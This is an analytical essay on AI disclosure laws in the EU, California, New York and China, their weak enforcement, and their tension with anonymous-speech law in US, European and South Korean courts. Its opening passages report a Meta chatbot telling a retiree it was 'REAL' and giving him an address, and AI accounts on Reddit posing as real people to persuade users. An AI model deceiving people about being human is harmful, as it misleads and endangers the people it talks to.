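# Mandatory AI disclosure laws: their results and their cost to speech

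## The kinds of AI disclosure rule and how to judge them

AI disclosure laws require companies, and sometimes individuals, to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or AI-generated content. The European Union, China and California have broad laws, and many other US states have narrower ones for chatbots, advertisements or election material. The EU's duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and are meant to reduce impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). In its survey of US law, *State of the (Artificial) Union* (2026), the law firm Alston & Bird expects states to keep using transparency as a main way of protecting consumers from AI.

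One case from 2025 shows the sort of deception that lawmakers have in mind. Meta ran a chatbot persona called Big sis Billie in Facebook's chats. A 76-year-old retiree, called Bue in news reports, repeatedly asked it whether it was real. "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" it answered, in an exchange reprinted by Futurism, and it gave him an address and a door code. He set out to meet her, fell badly on the way and died. *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, Reuters, 2025) revealed that Meta's internal guidelines allowed its bots to claim to be real. Yet the chat did carry a disclosure. According to Newser's *In Facebook's Chats, the 'Darker Side' of AI Emerges*, "AI" appeared under the persona's name and the conversation opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but new texts pushed the notice off the screen.

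The other case had no disclosure at all. Researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich released AI-run accounts into r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where nearly 4 million users debate contested topics. The accounts left more than 1,700 comments, according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. They posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In a defence quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers said the subject mattered enough to justify breaking the rules. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that Reddit responded with formal legal demands. Big sis Billie and the Reddit accounts were both bots, meaning online accounts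 or voices that run mainly on software and can pass for a person.

### Four kinds of rule

AI disclosure rules differ mostly in whom they bind, and the terms used here come from EU law. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses the system professionally. A platform, such as TikTok, distributes content that its users post. One company can hold two of these roles. For example, a firm that builds its own image generator and makes deepfakes with it is both provider and deployer. A firm that commissions an advertisement and lets the agency decide whether to use AI is neither.

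Some laws require a bot to identify itself. California's is the best known. According to CloseBot's *AI Chatbot Disclosure Requirements*, a vendor's guide, it dates from July 2019 and applies when someone uses a bot in a commercial transaction with intent to mislead. The duty falls on whoever uses the bot, whereas in the EU it falls on the provider, who must design the system so that people learn they are talking to an AI no later than the first interaction, unless this is already obvious. DLA Piper's (2026) comparison of US state laws found that nearly all cover only one-to-one conversations between a chatbot and a consumer. Some apply whether or not the consumer would have been misled, and in that respect are broader than the general law against deceptive business practices.

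Other laws require a label, meaning a visible or audible notice that content is AI-made. New York has required one in some advertising since 9 June 2026. A business that produces or creates an advertisement must conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer" in it, but only if the business actually knows that the performer is synthetic. According to the National Law Review, the term means a figure made with AI or software that gives the impression of a human performer but is not recognisable as any particular one. McDermott's *New York's synthetic performer disclosure law* gives the penalties as $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The EU requires deployers to label deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that falsely appear genuine. Most US states that regulate AI in political advertising have chosen a disclaimer over a ban, according to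 WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*.

A marking is a signal in a file or text that software can detect and people normally cannot. It may be a watermark, which the provider embeds in the content itself (as a statistical pattern in word choice, for instance), or provenance metadata, which is information attached to the file about how it was made, often in the industry format C2PA. The original text of the California AI Transparency Act, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.1*, used "manifest" for labels and "latent" for markings. Legislators rewrote the Act on 30 September 2026. In the version that CalMatters (2026) publishes, a provider must, where technically feasible, put a marking into images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or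 altered the content. The person who publishes the content does not have to do anything. The rewrite dropped an earlier duty to offer users a visible label, as well as the threshold that had exempted systems with a million monthly users or fewer.

The last kind of rule applies to platforms. From 1 January 2027 California will require any platform with more than 2 million monthly users to look for provenance data in the content it distributes, to show users whether that data identifies an item as AI-made, and to refrain from knowingly stripping it out. The rule covers only data that fits widely adopted technical standards (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026). A platform therefore has no duty under this rule to flag a fake that arrives without a marking, however obvious the fake is, and the rule can work only as well as the marking rule it depends on. The EU requires less of platforms. A platform that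 merely passes on other people's content is neither provider nor deployer under the AI Act, and the Commission only encourages it to preserve markings and labels. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labelling of deepfakes among the measures that very large platforms can take against systemic risks, but it does not mandate any particular measure (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, *Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026).

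Ordinary users encounter disclosure duties mostly in platforms' terms of service. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require users to label certain realistic AI content they post, while X lets users label it but does not explicitly require them to. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, counted 18 platforms with disclosure or labelling rules and found that they treat breaches of these rules more leniently than breaches of their content rules.

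A single law can combine several of these kinds of rule. China's Measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden markings, according to Starling Lab's *Data Integrity in the AI Era* (2026).

### Compliance, enforcement and deception

People who call one of these laws a success may mean that speakers obey it, that regulators enforce it, or that fewer people are deceived. A law can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

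The compliance rate is the share of cases covered by a rule in which someone made the required disclosure. Labels are easy to count, but the total number of cases is harder to find because it includes AI content that nobody disclosed. Rijsbosch and colleagues estimated the rate in two ways. First, they generated pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Second, they searched the platforms for posts on subjects such as war, floods and elections, and had expert annotators judge 500 of them by eye. Only 33% of the posts judged to be deepfakes carried a platform-applied label. The second figure is closer to real life, but it relies on human judgement, and the annotators agreed only moderately on some questions. Both figures measure how far platforms met an expectation, since the Digital Services Act does not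 strictly require the labels.

Enforcement actions are easier to count but harder to interpret. A law may produce no fines because everyone obeys it or because nobody enforces it. New York's advertising law could easily produce none. Croke Fairchild's *New York's Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* notes that the text names no enforcement authority, gives private parties no express right to sue, and leaves open whether a violation means one advertisement, one placement or one day. California's marking law does define the unit, as TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* described it in August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation and each day counts separately, so a company that ignored the law for 30 days would commit 30 violations and face $150,000 in penalties. Violation counts under the two laws would therefore be barely comparable.

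Measuring deception means comparing how many people came to believe something false, such as that a bot was a person or that a fabricated event happened, with how many would have believed it without the rule. Platforms' own reports are a poor substitute. In the EU's public database of moderation decisions, Rijsbosch and colleagues found that 9.31% of Instagram's entries from January 2025 to September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and that nearly all of those recorded a removal or a demotion. Nobody can work out from these entries how many fakes Instagram missed. If the number of removals doubled, the cause might be better detection or twice as many fakes.

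A platform can label more fakes without reducing deception. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all viewers believe a typical fake when nothing on the platform is labelled. The platform then labels a third of its fakes, and belief in those falls to 20%. But viewers start to take a missing label as a sign that content is real, and belief in the unlabelled fakes rises to 65%. If every fake gets the same number of views, average belief is still (1/3 × 20%) + (2/3 × 65%) = 50%, even though the platform could truthfully report a large rise in labels. Researchers call this tendency to trust unlabelled content the implied authenticity effect. Some of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels can increase belief in unlabelled misleading content, while others found that labels help people recognise AI content. Whether labels reduce deception overall depends on the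 size of each effect, which only experiments on viewers can measure.

### Four steps between a rule and a viewer

A label protects people only if four steps succeed. The rule must cover the speaker. Someone must then mark the content, visibly or invisibly. The mark must survive copying and uploading, and appear where people will see it. Finally, viewers must notice it and adjust what they believe. If, for illustration, each step works 70% of the time, all four will succeed about 24% of the time. Perfecting any one step would raise that only to about 34%.

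These laws cover less than the headlines about them suggest. The AI Act exempts purely personal, non-professional use of AI, and the Commission's guidelines apply this exemption to individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. The provider must still add a marking to such a video, but the Act doesn't require anyone to add a label. The Act also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is a study of whether people can tell an AI from a human in spoken conversation. This is similar to what happened on Reddit, though a study that used ordinary commercial chatbots might not qualify.

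Mainstream tools now do fairly well at marking their output: 15 of the 17 files that Rijsbosch and colleagues generated carried a detectable machine-readable signal. But when the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals had gone, although the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools can read generally survived. Provenance metadata is easy to lose, and C2PA acknowledges in its official explainer that people can remove it. Labels can also be hard to see. Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs in the post's description, where a viewer has to click to find them, and Big sis Billie's notice was accurate but scrolled out of view.

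The 33% figure for deepfakes covers every step up to the platform attaching a label. If 70% of viewers then noticed the label and took it into account, which is also an assumption, the label would correct the viewer in about 23% of views of those deepfakes.

Averages like these make the rules look more effective against deception than they are, because the failures are concentrated among people who intend to deceive. An ordinary user has little reason to remove a marking, but someone running a scam will choose a tool that adds none or remove the one it adds. If each of the three steps before the viewer succeeds only one time in ten for a determined deceiver's content, and 70% of viewers heed the label, the label works on seven views in ten thousand. A disclosure law could therefore have a respectable compliance rate that comes almost entirely from people who were not trying to deceive anyone.

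### What made the message and who sent it

Those honest speakers also bear the burden of disclosure, which depends on what the law makes them reveal. It may require them to disclose what made a message, as a label reading "AI-generated" does, or who sent it. An anonymous critic of a government can comply with the first kind of rule and stay anonymous, but not with the second. Rules about the sender are therefore more dangerous in any legal tradition that protects anonymous speech.

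Rules about the tool still burden speakers by compelling a statement they may not wish to make, and some studies have found that people engage less with AI-labeled content. Masnick (2026) argues in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* that the EU's marking duty will fall most heavily on people who use the tools properly.

California's legislators tried to stay on the "what" side. The provenance data that platforms must let users inspect excludes, by definition, anything that could reasonably be associated with a particular user. The free checking tool that each provider must offer may output personal information only with the express consent of the person concerned, and platforms have no duty to display any. The weak point may be the unique identifier in every marking. It doesn't name anyone, but a provider that logged which account produced each identifier could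 in principle trace a picture to its maker, and a court might order it to do so.

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, go further for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as making bookings or handling correspondence for someone. They read the article as also requiring an agent to disclose the person it acts for, so that someone is accountable for the result. That is reasonable when the agent is negotiating a contract. But the Commission also counts bots on social networks among the systems the article covers, and the exemption for personal use does not remove the duty, because the duty falls on the provider. On a literal reading, someone who had an agent argue politics under a pseudonym would lose the pseudonym, even though someone who typed the same words by hand would keep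 theirs.

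## Anonymous speech in law, and South Korea's real-name rule

In the United States, the kind of pseudonym that an AI agent's user might lose has had constitutional protection since 1960, when the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance in *Talley v. California*. The ordinance banned handbills that did not carry the name and address of the person issuing them. The Court wrote that persecuted groups had been able to criticise oppressive laws "either anonymously or not at all". *Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019), a study of how bot laws fit with free speech, treats *Talley* as the first case to tie anonymity to the First Amendment's protection of speech. In 1958 the Court had stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, but it relied on freedom of association.

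The Los Angeles ordinance covered every handbill in the city. *Talley* therefore left open whether a state could require names on election literature alone, where the state's reasons for doing so are stronger.

### Margaret McIntyre's leaflets

On 27 April 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a proposed school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, and others were signed only "CONCERNED PARENTS AND TAX PAYERS". A school official who supported the tax told her that unsigned leaflets broke Ohio's election law, but she handed out more the next evening. Voters rejected the tax twice before approving it. Five months later, the same official filed a complaint, and the Ohio Elections Commission fined her $100. She died during the case, and her executor continued it. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled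 in her favor by 7 votes to 2.

The first of Ohio's two reasons for its rule was that a name helps voters judge a leaflet. The majority answered that an author's identity is part of a document's content, which the author may include or omit, and that readers can see when a leaflet is unsigned. *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a summary by the Federal Election Commission, also includes the opinion's point that readers learn nothing from the name of a private citizen they have never heard of.

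The justices gave more weight to Ohio's other reason, preventing fraud and libel. But Ohio already had specific bans on false campaign statements, which the signing rule only helped to enforce. The rule also covered truthful leaflets, individuals acting alone on small budgets, votes on issues with no candidate to libel, and papers handed out months before polling day. The majority doubted that it would do much to stop a determined fraudster, who could sign a false name. They called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority", though they accepted that a state might be able to justify a narrower identification rule.

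Justice Thomas reached the same result by looking at history. In 1787 a Boston editor, Benjamin Russell, refused to print attacks on the draft Constitution unless the writers left their names with him. The Constitution's opponents denounced this as an assault on freedom of the press, and Russell backed down.

Justice Scalia, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissented. He noted that every state except California had a law of this kind, and that Massachusetts had passed the first in 1890. He thought a practice so old and widespread deserved a strong presumption of validity. He also thought the rule worked, because people who must sign a document are less likely to lie or sling mud in it. And he argued that a signing rule is easy to enforce, because an unsigned leaflet is illegal on its face, without anyone having to prove that its contents are false.

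That last argument works for names but not for AI labels. People can see that a leaflet has no name on it, but they can't tell that a video lacks a required AI label unless they already know that AI made it. Scalia's claim that identified people behave better is a factual one, and South Korea later tested something close to it.

The Court extended *McIntyre* twice. In *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999), it struck down a Colorado rule that made people collecting signatures for ballot proposals wear name badges. The justices objected less to Colorado's requirement that collectors file affidavits with their names and addresses, because an affidavit, unlike a badge, does not identify someone in the heat of an argument. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Court struck down an Ohio village's requirement that door-to-door canvassers, including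 Jehovah's Witnesses, first get a permit in their own names.

Other disclosure rules have survived. In *Citizens United* (2010), which freed corporate election spending, eight justices also upheld the federal rules that make sponsors identify themselves in campaign advertisements and report their spending. In *Doe v. Reed*, decided the same year, the Court refused to strike down a Washington law that let the state release the names of people who had signed a referendum petition. Lamo and Calo see very little difference between signing a petition and signing a pamphlet. Scalia and Thomas agreed, but Scalia would have upheld the laws in both *McIntyre* and *Reed*, while Thomas would have upheld neither.

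The rules that courts upheld mostly concerned money or official acts such as petitions. The ones they struck down forced people to put a name to their own arguments, or to give a name before they could speak at all. The *McIntyre* majority made this distinction between Ohio's law and the campaign-finance reporting that the Court had approved in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), because a report of spending reveals much less about someone's thoughts than a signed leaflet does.

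### When a state may compel a statement

A label reading "made by AI" does not identify anyone, so *McIntyre* does not settle whether a state can require one. A required label is still compelled speech, a statement the law forces a speaker to make. US judges apply several tests to compelled speech, and their choice of test often decides the case.

The hardest test to meet is strict scrutiny, under which the state must show a compelling interest and no less restrictive way of serving it. The *McIntyre* majority described something very close to this but called it "exacting scrutiny". Scalia observed that a demand for narrow tailoring is "ordinarily the kiss of death". In *Citizens United* the Court used the same term, "exacting scrutiny", for a looser test that requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important interest. It tightened that test in *Americans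 for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when it struck down California's blanket demand for the names of charities' major donors. A disclosure law must now also be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option.

Courts review rules requiring factual notices in commerce much less strictly. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) concerned a lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it offers, if the rule is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has since held that such rules may serve purposes other than preventing deception.

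The gentle rule has limits, and lower courts disagree about where they lie. Lamo and Calo describe two appeals courts that split over graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which one treated as information and the other as forced advocacy against smoking. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) the Supreme Court blocked a California law that made licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, post a notice about state-funded services that included abortion. The notice did not describe the clinics' own services, and its subject was controversial. The Court also blocked a requirement that unlicensed centres disclose that they had no licence. Although this was a plain fact, the state had not shown that there was a real problem to address, and the notice could drown out a centre's own message.

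*X Corp. v. Bonta*, decided in 2024 by the federal appeals court for the western states, is more relevant to AI. California had required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court held that the reports went well beyond commercial facts because they made companies take positions on contested political questions. It applied strict scrutiny and found that the requirement probably failed.

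Given these cases, New York's notice about synthetic performers has a fair chance under *Zauderer* because it is short and factual and concerns the advertiser's own advertisement. A required label on a satirical video about a senator is harder to defend because the video is not commercial speech. That distinction also matters in the litigation over election deepfakes. A rule for every bot or every AI-made image would cover both kinds of speech, and the state would have to justify it separately for each. Lamo and Calo advise legislators to regulate one context at a time, starting with commerce.

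### How a bot rule can unmask people

Lamo and Calo object to what happens after someone is accused of being a bot, though they concede that a duty to say "I am a bot" looks harmless to anonymity.

In their example, a Twitter account keeps posting eccentric criticism of local politicians. One of them, who is up for re-election, suspects the account is a bot and complains to a prosecutor under a law that requires election bots to disclose themselves. The prosecutor can only investigate by finding out who runs the account. If it is a bot, Twitter must hand over the operator's name so that a case can go ahead. If it belongs to a human critic, she must come forward and prove that she is human. No official procedure lets her do that without revealing who she is, so she loses her anonymity even though she has broken no law.

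US courts have safeguards for anonymous speakers in defamation cases. Under a New Jersey standard, a plaintiff who wants to unmask an online critic must notify the critic, identify the offending statements and produce evidence for every element of the claim. The court then weighs the harm on each side. The bot bills that Lamo and Calo examined had nothing similar. They suggest letting a platform or another third party certify that a human runs an account, and penalising people who try to silence someone with a false report.

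In 2019 they thought the danger was still modest, because someone accused of being a bot could show she was human by holding a conversation. Conversation no longer proves that. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges chatted with both a person and a language model. When the model was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

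They also object that a label interferes with artists whose work depends on the audience not knowing whether an account is automated. It does little about harms that come from the number of bots, such as a politician's thousands of fake followers, since people rarely inspect followers one by one. Labelling every bot would also let platforms and foreign governments filter out all bot speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* warns that imprecise labelling laws may suppress the people they are meant to protect. Similar worries shaped the lobbying over California's bot bill.

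The obvious reply is that a "made by AI" label does not identify anyone. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, make this point about the US bills of the time, which required people to disclose the use of AI but not the identity of the user. Weaver (2018), in *Everything Is Not Terminator*, accepted that some drafts of California's bill had constitutional flaws but thought that specific revisions could fix them.

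The reply is right about the label but incomplete about enforcement. How much a rule threatens anonymity depends largely on whom it binds. A regulator can check a duty on providers, like the EU's, by opening the chatbot and seeing whether it says it is an AI, without investigating any user. Enforcing a duty on whoever runs an account, like California's, means identifying that person. The hypothetical critic is therefore in danger under a rule on account holders but mostly safe under a rule on providers.

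### Anonymity at the European Court of Human Rights

European courts usually weigh anonymity against other people's rights. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression but permits restrictions that are necessary in a democratic society, and the European Court of Human Rights has never recognised an absolute right to anonymity online.

*Delfi v. Estonia* (2015) concerned a news site where readers could comment without registering. An article about a ferry company drew 185 comments, about 20 of them threats or abuse aimed at a man who controlled the company. Delfi deleted the abusive comments on the day his lawyers complained, about six weeks after they appeared. Estonian courts still made it pay €320, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 10, which protects freedom of expression. The court acknowledged that anonymity protects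 people from reprisals and helps ideas circulate, but noted that it comes in degrees, since a commenter can be unknown to the public and identifiable to the website. The ruling allows sites to be held liable for anonymous comments, which gives large commercial publishers a reason to require names.

In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (no. 3)* (2021), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights ruled against disclosure. At the request of Austrian politicians, the national courts had ordered the newspaper *Der Standard* to identify registered users who had insulted them in its forums. The Court found that this violated the newspaper's freedom of expression. The comments were harsh political speech, not incitement to violence, and the Austrian courts had not weighed the users' anonymity against the politicians' reputations before ordering disclosure.

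*Breyer v. Germany* (2020) is the closest of the three cases to a general identity rule. German law requires phone companies to record the name, address and date of birth of everyone who buys a prepaid SIM card. Two brothers challenged the law, and the judges found the interference with private life fairly limited and justified by law enforcement needs. They left open whether Article 10 gives phone users a right to anonymity. A government that wanted to make everyone online traceable could find some support in *Breyer*, though a record of who owns a phone number reveals less than a record of who wrote which comment.

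### South Korea's identity checks

In the mid-2000s, a series of online attacks on private individuals alarmed the South Korean public. Cho and Kim's *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012) describes the case of a woman who refused to clean up after her dog on the subway. A witness posted her photograph, and within days strangers had identified her and were looking for her relatives. The National Assembly responded by making commenters traceable. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who posted on a public message board.

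The Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the rule on 23 August 2012. Its judgment, available in English as *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), describes how the rule worked. Most sites paid credit-rating agencies to match a user's name against a resident registration number, phone number or credit card. Users could still post under pseudonyms that hid their identity from other readers. The site had to keep the identity record until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. A site that defied an order to comply faced a fine of up to 30 million won, or somewhat under $30,000. The rule first covered portals with 300,000 daily users and news sites with 200,000, which came to 35 websites in 2007. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 for every kind of site, and the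 number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153.

Researchers have measured the law's effect on abuse in several ways, with differing results. Cho and Kim collected about two million posts from the political forum of a major portal, where people used pseudonyms, and a smaller set from a newspaper forum that already displayed real names. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions before and after the law, and used the same months of the previous year as a check. Abusive posts became less common on the pseudonymous forum and did not change on the real-name one, as one would expect if traceability was the cause. But the improvement came from frequent posters, while occasional posters swore about as much as before. The study found no lasting fall in participation.

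*인터넷 게시판 실명제의 효과에 대한 실증 연구* ("An Empirical Study of the Effects of the Real-Name System for Internet Message Boards"), published by Seoul National University in 2010, found a stronger chilling effect. It reported that after the rule took effect, there were fewer posts, replies and participants, and users deleted more of their own posts.

The regulator's own figures were the least favorable to the rule. According to The Mary Sue's *South Korean Real Name Policy Proved Ineffective*, the Korea Communications Commission classed 13.9% of messages as malicious, and Poynter (2012), citing TechCrunch, reported that the rule had reduced them by only 0.9%. The share fell to about 13% if that means percentage points, but the change was too small to notice if it means a relative fall.

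Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, compared comments on 26 news sites during the campaign for the April 2012 general election. The law was still in force, but the government had announced its repeal and some sites had stopped checking identities. Cho and Kwon found that identity checks did not reduce abusive language and were even associated with more of it. Commenters who chose to log in through a social media account, which showed their profile to other readers, were more civil. Sites decided for themselves whether to keep checking, and users whether to show a profile, so both differences may partly reflect the kinds of people who commented under each arrangement. Still, the result suggests that people moderate their language more when acquaintances can see their comments than when a company holds a record of their identity.

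This evidence gives Scalia a little support. Traceability probably made some heavy users more polite on some sites, but none of the studies found the large drop in abuse that the law's supporters had hoped for. The studies may slightly understate what identity checks can do because, as Cho and Kim note, most big Korean sites already verified people at sign-up, and the law mainly changed what existing members knew about the consequences.

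The harms were easier to see. In July 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services run by the same company, in a country of about 50 million people. Poynter and The Mary Sue both link attacks on Korean sites to the identity data those sites held. Earlier sign-up checks were also a reason sites had this data, but the law forced them to keep it.

The Constitutional Court of Korea found that the rule also drove people to foreign websites beyond the reach of Korean law, and that many others had moved to social networks, which the regulator treated as private spaces and exempted. The rule burdened Korean companies but not their foreign competitors. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post on sites that required one.

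The judges accepted that fighting defamation was a legitimate aim but struck the rule down because less intrusive tools could achieve it. Police could trace offenders through IP addresses, sites could take posts down, and victims could sue. Offenders could also evade the check by using someone else's name and number, much as the *McIntyre* majority had said of leaflets. The judges also relied on the regulator's research, which showed no significant fall in defamatory posts. They wrote that the rule treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers" and concluded that the state could not restrict everyone's speech in advance for so little benefit.

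They did not rule out every identity check. In 2015 the same court upheld a separate rule for comments on news sites during election campaigns, but it struck that rule down in 2021. In 2022 it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public bodies, The Asia Business Daily reported. The complainant had wanted to post on boards including that of the National Human Rights Commission.

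### Proving one is human without giving a name

South Korea's websites identified their users in order to hold them responsible. Newer proposals aim to give sites some of the same control without collecting names. Adler and colleagues, a group of 32 people from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and civil society, proposed "personhood credentials", digital credentials that prove the holder is a real person and reveal nothing else. A government or another trusted body would check someone once, for example by looking at a physical document, and issue a credential to their phone. When a website requested proof, the phone would send a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that the user holds a credential without revealing the credential itself.

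Under the scheme, an issuer may give each person only one credential, and the holder must appear under a different pseudonym at each service. The services and the issuer must not be able to connect the pseudonyms, even if they pool their records. A forum could then allow one account per person and keep a banned user out without knowing anyone's name. Someone who wanted a thousand fake supporters would need a thousand credentials. A hacker who broke into the forum would find no registration numbers to steal, though other traces, such as network addresses, could still identify people.

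Such a credential would partly solve the problem of Lamo and Calo's accused critic. She could show the prosecutor that a person holds the account, but not that a person wrote the posts, because, as Adler and colleagues acknowledge, a holder can hand the account to an AI agent. Whether a bot law applies depends on whether a person wrote the posts, so a stubborn prosecutor would still have a reason to look for her. The credential works best as a limit on how many accounts one person can hold, so it suits harms of scale, such as fake followers, that a label does little about.

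Adler and colleagues also describe risks to free expression. People who doubt that a credential is anonymous may keep quiet. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. Readers may begin to discount anyone who speaks without one, even if the system is voluntary. They expect this to happen with AI agents, because once trustworthy owners verify their agents, an unverified agent will look suspicious and everyone with nothing to hide will have to verify. The same effect among human speakers would put pressure on an anonymous pamphleteer who merely preferred not to enrol. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system built on government papers would exclude them from the start.

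World, a private company's iris-scanning system, has verified about 18 million people, according to Porcelli. Idena verified people by having them take online tests at the same moment, but users rented out their credentials to operators who controlled many at once. This got around the limit on how many credentials one person could hold without any technical attack.

Porcelli proposes building on the digital identity wallet that EU countries must offer their residents. A single registered issuer would check the wallet and hand out a limited number of tokens, which it signs without seeing them. The person's browser would use one at each site. The site could check that the token was valid, but the issuer would not know where the person had used it. If every website queried the wallet directly, each would have to register with the authorities, and sites could recognise the same person across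 the web.

The design hides network addresses only if people also use an anonymity tool such as Tor, and the limit per person holds only once wallets restrict each user to one pseudonym at the issuer. It also doesn't try to identify AI-made content. Porcelli writes that a page a person vouches for "may be written by a machine".

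## California's bot disclosure law

California's Senate Bill 1001, which took effect on 1 July 2019, was the first US law aimed directly at online bots. It is the kind of rule that worried Lamo and Calo, because it binds whoever runs the account. Under its single prohibition, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), a prosecutor must prove that someone used a bot to communicate online with a person in California and meant to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The prosecutor must also prove that they did this to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the message, and that they were trying to encourage a commercial sale or influence a vote.

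### What the Act prohibits

An account counts as a bot under the Act if it is automated and "all or substantially all" of what it does or posts is "not the result of a person". Someone who runs a hundred fake accounts by hand is therefore not using a bot, even if the posts are false. The definition is harder to apply to a person who has a language model write every post and then approves each one, because the 2018 text doesn't specify whether such a post is the result of the person or the software.

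Intent to mislead people about a bot's identity may be fairly easy to show. The law firm Cooley suggests it could be enough to prove that a company deliberately used a bot people could reasonably mistake for a human and did not disclose that it was a bot.

Deception about content is a separate requirement, and the Act does not define "content". Suppose a furniture shop's bot calls itself Anna, chats about her weekend, and correctly says that a sofa costs $900 and will arrive on Tuesday. The customer is misled only about Anna. A court might decide that Anna's weekend is part of the content, or that the Act doesn't apply because everything about the purchase was true.

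The Act covers only bots used to influence sales or votes, but lawyers have read both categories broadly. Sampson and Van Eecke write in *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* that the commercial part generally covers any customer-service bot. Cooley's example is a support bot that gently suggests renewing a subscription, and the firm warns that posts on race or immigration might count as attempts to influence a vote. The Act still leaves out a lot of deception. For example, it probably does not cover a romance scammer's bot that asks its victim for a loan, because the bot isn't selling anything.

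The Act makes disclosure a defence rather than a direct requirement. A person who discloses that an account is a bot is not liable under the Act, provided the notice is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform the people the bot interacts with. The defence does not extend to other laws, so a company whose labelled bot makes false claims about a product is still subject to ordinary consumer law.

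The ban covers bots on public-facing websites and apps of any size, so a deceptive sales bot is as unlawful on a small shop's website as on Facebook. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, told its readers that the law targets only platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors. That figure is part of the Act's definition of "online platform", a term the Act uses only in a clause sparing "service providers of online platforms", such as web hosts, from any duty.

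The mistake is understandable. In the June 2018 draft, a bot had to be an account "on an online platform", and platforms could be any size. On 24 August the California Legislature added the 10 million figure to the definition of a platform but removed platforms from the definition of a bot. If it had made only the first change, the law would have worked as EFF described.

### How the bill shrank

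Senator Bob Hertzberg, a Los Angeles Democrat, introduced a much broader bill in February 2018. Its supporters were thinking of the Russian accounts in the 2016 election and the trade in fake followers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bots* (2018) describes a company, Devumi, that had sold more than 200 million Twitter followers to over 200,000 customers. The advocacy arm of Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, and its *Common Sense Supports BOT Act to Identify Bot Accounts on Social Media* (2018) put the number of bot accounts on Facebook and Twitter at 100 million. The California Chamber of Commerce and seven trade associations opposed the bill.

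The March version covered misleading bots used for any purpose. It also required sites with 50 million or more monthly US visitors to let users report suspected bots, investigate each report within 72 hours, decide whether to label or remove the account, and report regularly to the state's Attorney General. In April Hertzberg agreed to add a presumption that anyone using an undisclosed bot intended to mislead.

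In a letter of 21 May, EFF (2018) asked Hertzberg to withdraw the bill. It objected that a label on every bot would compel speech from artists and satirists as well as fraudsters, and it cited an early draft of Lamo and Calo's paper. Its most practical objection was that it expected people to use the reporting system against human speakers. Platforms would have to guess who was human from clues such as network addresses, mouse movements and typing rhythm, and could mislabel people who use privacy tools or disabled people who dictate their posts. Trolls would also file false reports, as anti-vaccine activists had done on Facebook to silence defenders of vaccines. EFF later added that people contesting a label might have to prove their identity and so lose their anonymity.

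EFF based this forecast on other takedown systems, since the bill's own system was never used. EFF also overstated the pressure to delete. The draft required platforms to decide on a report within 72 hours, but they could decide to leave the account alone. Still, a large platform with thousands of reports would probably have automated these decisions to meet the deadline, and the bill gave wrongly labelled users no right of appeal.

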